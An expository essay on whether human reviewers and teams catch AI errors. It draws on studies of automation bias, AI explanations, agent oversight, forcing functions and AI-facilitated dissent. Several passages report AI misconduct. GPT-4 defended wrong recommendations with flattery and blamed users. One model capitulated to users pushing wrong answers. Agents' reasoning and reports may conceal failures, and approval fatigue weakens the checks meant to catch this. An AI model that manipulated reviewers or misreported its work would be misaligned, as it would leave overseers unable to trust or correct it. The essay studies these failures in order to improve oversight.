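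One way round this is for a court to fine each signer separately, as in Kansas, so that adding a name doesn't reduce anyone else's fine. But five lawyers may then all check the same citations or, more likely, all sign without checking them. A better way would be to have fewer signers, all of whom have done the work.

The parties can also agree beforehand to share the cost of one check. In the example, two lawyers would each pay $300, which is less than the $500 each expects to lose. Joint liability of the kind Wilner imposed encourages such agreements, because either firm might have to pay the whole bill if the other can't. It also spares the victim from proving who did what. Joint liability suits organisations that choose to work together and can negotiate, like the two firms in *Lacey*. It would work much less well for the bank employee and an AI supplier, because the employee has no say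 in the contract and far less money.

One advantage of holding organisations accountable is that they control the things that most affect errors: deadlines, tools, staffing and who covers for whom. An individual lawyer can't easily change any of these. The US rules have moved towards organisational accountability. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that Rule 11, as then written, allowed sanctions only against the individual who signed a court filing, not the firm, partly so that signers would feel personally responsible. A 1993 amendment made firms jointly responsible for their lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances.

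But a large firm may barely notice a fine and may pass the cost on to its clients. An organisation can also accept responsibility in a statement without requiring any particular person to do anything. Fines on organisations therefore work best when combined with a requirement to make a specific change, as when Robinson required the lead lawyer to introduce checking procedures and file a description of them with the court.

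The evidence that any of these penalties deters people is weak. *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case about invented citations, was supposed to be a warning, but *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) questions how well Rule 11 deters lawyers from filing such material and proposes amending the rule. Robinson called the number of cases "staggering", citing a researcher who had recorded 509 by November 2025. Far more lawyers were using AI by then, so we can't tell how many cases there would have been without the fines.

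Compensation should usually come from the organisation that benefited from the work, because it can pay and the victim shouldn't have to work out who inside it was at fault. A named person should be responsible for checking, with the time and sources to do it and the authority to stop the work. Blame should depend on what each person neglected or concealed, and sometimes nobody will deserve much. The charity would therefore correct the claim and return any money it owes, the director would explain why nobody covered for the data officer, and the project worker would get a better template for their notes.

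## Does a human reviewer catch the errors?

The most common remedy for AI errors is to have a named person check the work before it goes out. Reviewers catch some errors, but probably fewer than most organisations assume, and seeing the AI's output is part of the reason. In a large test from October 2026, people who saw an AI's suggestions corrected fewer of its mistakes than people who worked without them.

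### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer needs causal power, which is the ability to change or stop the output, or at least prevent its effects. They need epistemic access, which is enough knowledge to recognise a problem and know what would fix it. They need self-control, which includes the ability to stay focused on the task. They also need fitting intentions, because a person who could prevent an error may not want to.

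A manager might have to approve AI-written market reports, each by the end of the day. The manager can refuse to sign, but approving is easier because a refusal delays a client and requires an explanation. A bigger problem is that the manager has the report but not the interviews and sales figures behind it, so the manager can't tell from the page whether the model has dropped a qualifier.

Attention also suffers, because after forty sound reports it is hard to read the next one as though it might be false. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind will wander. Reviewers also have more reason to be quick than careful, because the company notices when a report is late but nobody hears about an error that careful reading prevented.

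This manager partly meets all four conditions and may still miss most errors. Sterz and colleagues also point out that the arrangement is odd, because organisations often adopt an AI expecting it to make better decisions than human experts, and then rely on those same experts to catch its mistakes.

### Does a person improve on the AI?

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three things that oversight can achieve. A person can take over when the AI fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that the two together do better than either alone. The last, called synergy, is the most demanding.

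In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 to examine whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises their results, which they measured roughly in standard deviations. People with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. The combination beat the person by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better.

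The type of task also mattered. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that human–AI combinations lost performance on decisions but gained on creating content. It adds that the studies from 2022–23 showed no overall gain or loss.

In an example from the meta-analysis that *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Suppose a reviewer corrects 8 of the AI's 27 errors but also changes 12 of its 73 right answers to wrong ones. That gives exactly this result, and the reviewer could honestly report having caught eight errors. In general, review raises accuracy only if

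*c*(1 − *a*) > *sa*

where *a* is the share of answers the AI gets right, *c* is the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects, and *s* is the share of right answers the reviewer spoils. With an AI that is right 73% of the time, *c* must be at least 2.7 times as large as *s*. At 95% it must be 19 times as large, and at 99%, 99 times. A reviewer whose skill stays the same can therefore go from helpful to harmful as the AI improves.

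Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, and newer systems may work better with people. The same team now runs *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates automatically. Across 1,955 comparisons, people with an AI beat people alone by 0.53 on average. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with an AI did 0.35 worse on average than the better of the two alone. Results vary so much between studies that these averages are a poor guide to any particular job. Fewer than a tenth of the comparisons tested the AI alone, and without that test an organisation can't tell whether its reviewers add anything.

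A reviewer can be valuable even without improving average accuracy. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A pharmacist who wrongly queries a dozen harmless prescriptions but stops one lethal one is well worth having, even though they would score badly on a simple count of right and wrong decisions.

### Automation bias

Automation bias takes two forms: accepting a machine's wrong output, and missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Sterz and colleagues quote a well-known description of the bias, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Relying on a machine that is nearly always right saves effort and usually works, but it becomes a problem for oversight when people rely on the machine almost as much when it is wrong.

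*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. They switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad only to some extent. People who had used AI before were slightly less likely to accept a correction they needed (47.1%, compared with 51.0% for people who hadn't), so experience does not always make people more trusting.

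In the October 2026 test, people judged the behaviour of AI systems, which is a common form of oversight. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 questions. Some questions asked whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive, and others concerned facts, reasoning or bias. Three raters answered each question, and the researchers treated the most common response as the human answer.

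Without help, the raters were right on 62.5% of the questions and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. They made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to trust would have reached 78.0%.

The researchers tried two ways of helping the raters. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers, each with a short reason, shown in random order with no sign of which one Sonnet preferred. In the second, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

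| Help for the raters | Right on all questions | Right when Sonnet alone was wrong | Right when Gemini alone was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | – | 21.8% |

Sonnet got about 35 of every 100 questions wrong. Unaided raters answered about 13 of those 35 correctly, while raters with Sonnet's help answered only about 7 correctly. This drop isn't visible in the overall scores because the help also made people more accurate where the model was right. An organisation that looked only at the overall score of 64.5% would conclude that Gemini's help had improved its oversight, even though raters with that help corrected far fewer of Gemini's errors.

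Offering several answers seldom helped raters notice when the model's first choice was wrong, although that was its purpose. On questions about deception, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another answer on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. When questions about cultural knowledge were split into smaller ones, Gemini answered 96% of the smaller questions itself, so raters had little left to do but approve.

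The effects also varied widely. Both kinds of help raised accuracy on questions about bias by more than 30 points, but Sonnet's suggestions lowered it by 26 points on one set of factual questions, where the assistant had no access to a search engine. Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons don't establish that the help caused the differences. The raters also weren't professional auditors with a stake in the answer. Still, the drop in useful corrections appeared with both models and both methods, so it is hard to attribute to one interface.

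### When the AI explains itself

Lane and colleagues ran a field experiment on real decisions to test explanations, which seem an obvious way to improve a reviewer's access to the facts. Written reasons made evaluators follow an AI's recommendations more often.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with MIT Solve, which runs funding competitions for social projects. In the first round of a competition on health equity, 72 experts and 156 other volunteers decided which of 48 proposals met a minimum standard. Some worked alone, while others saw a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the proposal, with or without a written rationale.

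Evaluators who saw an AI recommendation, with or without reasons, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. When the AI gave reasons, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often on criteria that called for personal judgement, but there was no significant difference on criteria they could check against facts. Experts were as susceptible to the AI's influence as non-experts.

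More compliance would be fine if the reasons helped people follow good advice and reject bad advice. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) reports that evaluators did better with either kind of AI help than without it, but that the rationales brought no further improvement. In the 2026 version of the work, according to Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with explanations did not. The explanations suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects the AI's advice, and evaluators turned down more proposals that an independent expert panel would have passed.

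That panel could also be wrong, since nobody can look up whether an unusual health project deserves funding. But mistaken rejections are particularly bad errors for a reviewer to miss, because a rejected proposal gets no further review and nobody learns what it might have achieved. A weak proposal that passes will still be reviewed by other evaluators in the next round.

An AI's explanations can improve the average diagnosis but make reviewers less likely to catch the AI's mistakes. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnoses. Explanations raised their accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right, which it was in 73% of cases, and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

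Experience may partly protect people from incorrect advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reviews research in which experienced physicians resisted such advice better than laypeople did when both saw explanations. It also concludes that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to an AI's advice, but does not necessarily help them tell correct advice from incorrect.

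An eye-tracking study of hospital shift planning, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), suggests why. Participants welcomed the explanations, which changed neither how much advice they accepted nor how confident they felt. But they spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to be checking. The model that produced the answer also produced the reasons, so if it misread the source, the two will usually agree. Reading a good explanation can feel like verification, but it is closer to the pilots comparing their dials with the wrong speed card.

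### Asking the model whether it is sure

A reviewer who still has doubts can question the model. Walsh's MIT Sloan article *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who did this while using GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in the model's replies.

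GPT-4's replies supported its recommendations more strongly as consultants challenged them further, including when the recommendations were wrong. When consultants first questioned a recommendation, the model typically added statistics and other supporting material. If they persisted, its replies included apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further questions produced a wider mix of appeals to logic, credibility and rapport. Some replies blamed the user, as in "it seems you did not provide any financial data".

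Stackpole (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* that the study included 244 consultants. If the 72 were the consultants in that group who tried to validate the model's answers, more than two-thirds never tried. GPT-4 is several generations old, and we can't tell from a list of its tactics how many consultants it persuaded.

This kind of check would be weak even without GPT-4's style. As with the ten supportive replies, a defence is little evidence for an answer if the model would defend a wrong one almost as readily. Suppose a reviewer is 70% sure of the model's answer, and the model defends right answers 95% of the time and wrong ones 85% of the time. Hearing a defence, however impressive, should then raise the reviewer's confidence only to 72%. If the reviewer instead looks up the figure in a source that confirms 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones,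 confirmation should raise their confidence to 98%.

A more agreeable model is no more reliable when a reviewer questions its answer. When Naveed and Fain's simulated users kept pushing for a wrong answer, GPT-5.4-mini often gave in. A reviewer who says "I think this is wrong" to such a model may get it to retract a true statement. In both cases, the reply depends on the earlier conversation and the reviewer's phrasing, and only weakly on the facts.

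A reviewer can still usefully ask the AI where a number came from and then check that source. Walsh's article likewise recommends checking facts outside the chat and using separate AI systems to criticise the output.

### Reviewing an agent's work

An AI agent plans and carries out a task in many steps, so a reviewer has much more to consider than the single answers discussed so far. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people cannot reliably oversee agents as companies currently design and use them.

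One reason reviewers miss errors is the volume of material. To follow an agent, a reviewer has to read its plans, reasoning, tool choices, messages to other agents and output. The agent's speed makes this harder. If an agent takes 240 steps in ten minutes and a reviewer needs 20 seconds to judge each one, the review takes 80 minutes. The reviewer must either slow the agent to an eighth of its speed or skip most of the steps. If they check every tenth step and only one step is harmful, they have a 10% chance of seeing it.

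The records are also scattered across components that can change or disappear, so a person may be unable to answer even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan. Mitchell and colleagues add that the agent's account can be misleading, because its stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions and its reports may conceal failures. Reading only the final report is therefore a poor substitute for following the work.

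Many agents ask for permission before certain actions, but someone who receives these requests all day develops "approval fatigue" and stops paying close attention to what they are approving. They therefore have less control than the requests make it appear. The reviewer is usually also the person who wants the task done. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which even experienced programmers took shortcuts, treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its automated tests.

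The paper's larger claim is that overseeing a machine gradually makes people worse at overseeing it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. If developers then use people's approvals as training data, careless approvals could train later agents to treat errors as acceptable.

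This is a position paper, and the evidence is much stronger on divided attention, which researchers have studied for decades, than on long-term loss of skill among people who use agents, which are still new. Mitchell and colleagues don't conclude that oversight is hopeless. They want developers to build deliberate pauses into agents and help overseers regain their grasp of the situation. They also want employers to rotate overseers before they tire and keep them practising the underlying work.

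Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) distinguishes three ways to oversee agents: auditing the work afterwards, monitoring it in real time, and steering it. An approval button on its own is a weak form of steering, because the person has to decide without the knowledge that monitoring or an audit would provide.

### Paying people to watch a reliable machine

Even with better interfaces, reviewers still need a reason to check the AI's work. In research described in an article from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that the more reliable an AI becomes, the harder and more expensive it is to motivate people to oversee it.

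Suppose a reviewer values the effort of a proper check at $5, and the employer pays a reward for each error the reviewer catches. A reviewer who cares only about money will check if the expected reward is at least $5. The reward must therefore be at least $50 if one output in ten is wrong, $500 if one in a hundred is wrong, and $5,000 if one in a thousand is wrong. The employer could pay for each check instead, but would then need a way to distinguish a real check from a glance.

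Most reviewers also care about doing the job well, so these figures exaggerate the problem. But a busy, conscientious reviewer faces a similar trade-off between a check that almost never finds an error and work that somebody is waiting for.

The HBS AI Institute reports a study by Alex Chan in which people made loan decisions with the help of an AI. They readily used its predictions, but were less eager to see explanations when these might reveal that a profitable decision was unfair. If a bank lets its staff choose whether to open explanations, they may therefore leave them unopened when they matter.

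### When reviewers do catch errors

People can be good at this work without AI help. In Shi and colleagues' test, unaided raters recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans in one set of detailed plans for AI agents, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for raters given the two kinds of AI help. The unaided raters probably did well because a detailed plan spells out its dangerous step, and most adults know what is dangerous around the house or at work.

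People who work with an AI can also succeed where it fails. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) compared how people answered questions alone and with a model. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B raised their accuracy by 16 points on average and OpenAI's GPT-4o raised it by 24, although GPT-4o was far better than Llama when each worked alone. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone. The researchers think this reflects a skill that includes getting useful material from the model and checking it for errors. This suggests that a model can help a person even when its own answer is wrong, for example by supplying a method that the person applies correctly.

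Reviewers also caught errors in some of the legal cases. Michael Wilner in *Lacey* and the opposing lawyers in Kansas could look for each cited case in a legal database, so they didn't need to understand how a language model works.

In most of these examples, the reviewer could compare the output with something that did not come from the AI, such as a database or their own knowledge of the subject. The error was also visible at the level of detail they were reading. This fits the 2024 meta-analysis, in which human–AI combinations did best when the person was already better than the AI. It also fits Lane and colleagues' finding that evaluators who clicked more on the AI's factual reasons for rejecting a proposal overrode the AI more often, although they may have clicked more because they already had doubts.

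Shi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on AI more appropriately when it gave them search results and evidence without its own verdict. Asking reviewers for their judgement before they see the AI's answer may also help.

Another design has a person decide only the uncertain cases. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that produce a set of possible answers with a statistical guarantee that the right one is in it, say, 95% of the time. The machine decides if the set contains one answer, and a person chooses among them if it contains more. On some tasks this was more accurate than letting people choose freely. The set resembles the list of answers that did badly in Shi and colleagues' test, but it comes with a guarantee and people see it only when the machine is unsure. Nobody checks the answer when the machine is confident, however, so the design offers no protection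 against confident errors.

### Reviewers in name only

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three of their conditions (causal power, epistemic access and self-control) together make a person morally responsible. If they are right, we can also use the conditions to judge when a reviewer is not to blame. An organisation can give someone the role of catching errors by adding a single line to a procedure. If it doesn't also give them the sources, the time and the authority to stop the work, they have role responsibility without the means to fulfil it, and it would be unfair to blame them for what they miss.

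The junior associate in the Kansas case was close to this position, but the lead lawyer, who signed without reading, was not. The manager with the market reports is somewhere in between, because they can't check a claim against interviews they have never seen but can ask for the interviews. They share the blame if they sign for months without asking.

Whoever appoints a reviewer should therefore be able to say what the reviewer will check and against what, how long that takes, and what happens if the reviewer says no. The charity can answer easily. Its data officer compares the paragraph with the survey file, which takes perhaps ten minutes, and the charity holds the application until the wording is right. An organisation running an agent that takes hundreds of steps an hour may have no good answers. It then has to slow the agent down, restrict what it can do, or accept that some errors will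 get through and take responsibility for them itself.

Reviewers can also protect themselves and their readers by stating what they checked. A note such as "I compared this paragraph with the project worker's notes, but have not seen the survey" is less reassuring than a signature, but it shows the next reader that nobody has yet checked the paragraph against the survey.

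## Can a team be organised so that doubts surface?

A team can arrange its work so that doubts come up before review, while a claim is still easy to change. By the time a reviewer sees it, the claim is usually finished and its writers already believe it. Members can write down their own views before they see the AI's, use a facilitator to draw out what each of them knows, or have someone argue the other side. In studies of these methods, people who commit to a view first copy fewer of an AI's mistakes, and an AI facilitator can get quiet members to contribute. Assigning someone to disagree helps less, partly because people find staged disagreement easy to ignore.

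### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

In the simplest method, which targets automation bias, each person studies the problem and writes down an answer before seeing the AI's, then decides whether to change it. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can go on. Medicine already used such steps, including checklists and a compulsory pause before a diagnosis.

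Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing functions with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI, which picked out the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them. Some saw its suggestion at once, while the forcing functions made others answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it.

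| How participants worked | Found the right ingredient, all questions | Found it when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 42% | 49% |
| Saw the AI's suggestion at once | 56% | 8% |
| Had a forcing step first | 57% | 27% |

The forcing steps kept the benefit of the AI and more than tripled the share of its errors that people corrected, but people with no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. The three steps did not differ significantly, so a short wait may work about as well as committing to an answer.

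If five people on a team noticed errors independently at these rates, at least one would notice a given error 34% of the time after seeing the AI's answer immediately, 79% of the time with a forcing step, and 97% of the time without AI. The first two figures are probably too high, because people who have read the same wrong answer do not notice errors independently.

Forcing steps also have drawbacks. Participants found systems with these steps more complex, and people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. The steps helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy thinking hard chose the best replacement 11% of the time with a forcing step and 2% without. Everyone else did so 6% of the time with the step and 3% without, a difference that was not significant. A team therefore can't assume that the step will help its least engaged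 member.

Two later medical trials tested judging a case before seeing a language model's answer. In Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues' (2026) *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, 53 doctors diagnosed difficult kidney cases, saw GPT-5's suggestion and could then revise their answer. They listed the right diagnosis in 25% of cases before seeing the suggestion and 58% after, while 44 doctors who had no AI did so in 37%. Only one of 69 correct first answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. But doctors corrected only 85 of the 178 wrong first answers for which GPT-5's suggestion was right.

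Committing to an answer may therefore protect good judgements and also make bad ones harder to give up. The trial can't establish either effect, because no group saw GPT-5's answer first. GPT-5 was also right in 77% of cases, so many of the 69 correct answers were probably not followed by bad advice. Doctors who expected help gave worse first answers than doctors who had no help, perhaps because they tried less hard.

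*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders by giving 70 doctors a version of GPT-4 set up as a diagnostic partner. Doctors who saw its opinion first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, but the difference was not significant. The doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The model alone scored about as well as either group, and judging first helps less when an AI makes few mistakes for people to catch.

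The trial also revealed a problem with the usual way of judging first. Doctors in that group pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the doctors' answers, but apparently it didn't. In a sample of these cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. A team that wants a second opinion should therefore hide its private judgements from the model until the model has answered.

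Other forcing functions ask people questions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. The assumptions group accepted fewer faulty drafts than the "what if" group, but not significantly fewer than the group with no questions. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group was less likely than the no-question group to judge the drafts correctly. Participants nevertheless found the "what if" questions more helpful than the assumptions questions.

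*Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forcing functions made automation bias worse in some studies and mentions doctors who tire of constant alerts. It seems better to use one forcing function on an important claim than to attach questions to everything an AI produces.

### Drawing out what one person knows

Private judgements help a team only if members share them in the discussion. An AI facilitator can help with hidden profiles, where the key facts are scattered among the members. It follows the conversation, asks quiet members what they know and keeps track of the points for and against each option.

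Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, tested this with 281 groups of five. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. The members' combined facts favoured Eldoron, but each member's own facts favoured Myloria. In some groups, GPT-4o, which had none of the facts, posted a message every 90 seconds.

Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without one. Every member contributed something new in 61% of the groups with the facilitator, compared with 39% of those without. Yet only 23% of the groups with the facilitator chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of those without, a difference that could easily be chance.

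More facts would have helped some groups, but many already had enough. If the groups with an AI facilitator had counted the good and bad points they mentioned, 63% would have chosen Eldoron. Many evidently heard the decisive facts but stayed with their first favourite. Across all the groups, the points raised about Myloria were more closely related to the final choice than those about Eldoron.

The AI's messages averaged 79 words, compared with nine for human facilitators in other groups, and participants found the AI more distracting. It also addressed people by name much more often. Some participants said this reminded them to share what they knew, while others felt singled out.

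A newer test had a better result. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose among candidates for a faculty job. As each group talked, GPT-5 rated how useful it would be to summarise the conversation, nudge a quiet member or play devil's advocate. It intervened only if one of these scored more than 70 out of 100. It wrote to everyone in some groups and to each member privately in others. With either version, 56.5% of groups chose the best candidate, compared with 32.6% of groups without AI.

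Each group had six facts about the best candidate that only one member knew. Groups without AI mentioned 1.7 of them on average, and groups with a shared AI facilitator mentioned 2.3. Groups with private AI messages mentioned 1.9, not significantly more than groups without AI, but they spent less of the discussion repeating what everyone knew. Participants rated the shared facilitator as easier to use than the private messages.

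Part of the improvement may have come from GPT-5 being a better model than GPT-4o and choosing when to intervene. But the groups also started from different positions. In the job task, each member's facts favoured a different candidate, so the groups began with a real disagreement. In the groups choosing a city, the members began with the same wrong favourite.

A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may have come from persuading a last doubter to join two colleagues who were already right. The same pressure could persuade a doubter who is right to join a wrong majority. GPT-5 also used summaries, nudges and objections together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

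### Assigned and sincere dissent

A team that already favours a plan needs someone to argue against it. The traditional method is to appoint a devil's advocate, who attacks the plan whatever they think of it. The others reply, and the group then decides. This is meant to prevent premature agreement, and it gives one person the role responsibility for raising objections.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether assigned dissent works as well as sincere dissent. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments. Participants who favoured low compensation in a case learned that two other people agreed with them. A third person either agreed too or argued for high compensation. Some participants believed this dissenter was sincere, and others believed the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were scripted and identical,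 so only the dissenter's apparent sincerity differed. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) recount in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* that the devil's advocate in the earlier study seemed mainly to make people think of more support for their original view. Their own experiment compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates: one known to believe the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. This time they measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed, and the sincere dissenter did better than all three.

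In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that you can't argue with someone who is pretending. A sincere challenger also breaks the majority's unanimity, which frees others to speak even if the challenger is wrong.

These experiments support the main objection to staged dissent. A team that answers a criticism nobody believes may finish with more arguments for its plan and feel it has tested the plan thoroughly. But the studies measured what people thought and proposed, so they don't show how often teams become complacent in this way.

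Assigned dissent can still be useful. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* compared using a devil's advocate with dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates a plan and a counter-plan based on opposite assumptions. In 25 groups working on a complex planning task, those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer. Both methods stage the disagreement, so the comparison doesn't show whether either is better than ordinary discussion.

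A team should look for a real dissenter before appointing a critic. Asking members for their judgements privately makes this easier, since the answers show who is least sure of the claim. If everyone sincerely agrees, an appointed critic is probably better than none.

### Can an AI be the dissenter?

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) suggests that a single dissenting AI reduces the pressure on people to conform, but that wide disagreement confuses them. In the experiment, 348 people made predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000, with advice from one, three or five AIs that were each right 70% of the time. People relied too much on panels that agreed unanimously. Small panels made people more accurate than a single AI did, and larger ones brought no further gain.

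The AIs disagreed because they read the same case differently, so their disagreement was a sign that the case was hard. An objection written on request is weaker evidence, because a model can produce one against almost any plan.

Dissent is hardest when the doubter has less power than everyone else. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". Their instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the juniors a bold one. The juniors also believed that their pay depended on the seniors. Each group held one discussion without AI and one with it.

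In half the groups, GPT-4o posted a gentle counterargument after every eight messages. In the others, the junior could also send it objections privately. GPT-4o paraphrased them and posted them as its own, so that nobody could identify the dissenter. The seniors didn't know about this feature. Afterwards, the juniors rated their experience from 1 to 7.

| Juniors' average rating | No AI | AI made its own objections | AI also relayed the junior's objections |
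|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

When the AI made only its own objections, juniors felt less isolated, and one said it helped not to be the only person who stood out. Having the AI relay the juniors' objections was meant to protect them but made them feel worse. Seniors often disregarded the AI, and one explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it". This did juniors little harm when the objection was the AI's own, but when the AI relayed a junior's objection, the junior had to watch colleagues dismiss it.

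About 80% of the groups' decisions matched the seniors' preferences. The tasks had no right answer, so these decisions weren't necessarily bad, but the AI did not give the juniors much influence. Only 12 juniors used each version, all the participants were Korean, and the seniors' power was partly staged, so the ratings are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

An AI's objections can protect a human dissenter by making disagreement seem normal, but only if that person can still speak. When the AI speaks in their place, it comes closer to replacing them. This also affects accountability, because if the decision turns out badly, the record will show that the AI objected and that the junior team member seemed to have nothing to say. One participant asked who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision.

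Lee and colleagues suggest requiring a short reply from every member before a vote, to make objections harder to ignore. They did not test this, and people could satisfy the rule with a sentence they hadn't thought about. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) proposes that an AI that objects too much could overload a group and worsen its decisions, though this is also untested. A junior quoted in the paper said that if the outcome would be the same anyway, it was better to save the energy.

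### Telling colleagues what came from AI

Members can also bring AI into a discussion without saying so. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), which discusses the same experiment, distinguishes four ways in which AI enters group communication. In one, a person passes on AI-generated content, and in another, a person chooses which of the AI's output to show. Someone who asks a chatbot five times and shares only the answer they like misleads their colleagues about the evidence, even if every word of that answer is accurate.

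Under a simple disclosure rule, members mark the parts that AI wrote, state what information the model had, and mention any conflicting answers. With this rule, the three analysts who asked the same chatbot would have seen that they had only one source, and the lawyers at K&L Gates would have known that the outline they received needed checking.

None of these experiments tested whether disclosure improves a team's decisions, and it may lead people to pay less attention to the AI's messages. The messages to the seniors were labelled as coming from an AI, and several participants said they might have paid more attention if the messages had seemed to come from a person. Hiding the label, however, would deceive colleagues about how many people share a doubt.

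It would be better for a team member to read the AI's objection, check it against the evidence and, if convinced, raise it in their own name while saying where it came from. The dissent is then sincere, and colleagues can argue with a person who holds that view.

### Five people draft a claim

Suppose five researchers have tested a reading app in twelve schools, with twelve other schools for comparison. In their results table, pupils who used the app gained six points on a reading test, while the others gained two. The analyst knows four of the app schools sent no final scores, but assumes the scores are late. The fieldworker knows those four schools gave up because weaker readers couldn't follow the app, but doesn't know they are missing from the table. The junior researcher has noticed that the test includes words the app teaches. The team leader wants to write that the app improves children's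 reading.

Before anyone opens the team's shared model, each member spends ten minutes writing down the strongest claim they would sign, how sure they are, and one fact the others may not know. Nobody can read these notes until all five members have submitted theirs. The leader is 90% sure of the broad claim and the junior is 50% sure of a narrower one. The three analysts skipped this step, so they never learned how little each knew independently of the chatbot's answer.

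One member then opens a new conversation and gives the model the results table and the study plan, but not the notes or the leader's preferred conclusion. The model drafts "The app improves children's reading" and, when the member asks what is missing, lists the number of schools that finished. A sycophantic model can't echo an opinion it hasn't been given, so this step guards against the reinforcing loops that misled Torres and Brooks. The team saves this answer before giving the model all five notes and asking which facts appear in just one of them.

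The draft goes to everyone with the AI-written sentence marked. A comment says that the model was given the results table but not the school records, and that nobody has yet compared the sentence with the original scores. In the charity's case, such a comment would have revealed that the chatbot had never been given the survey.

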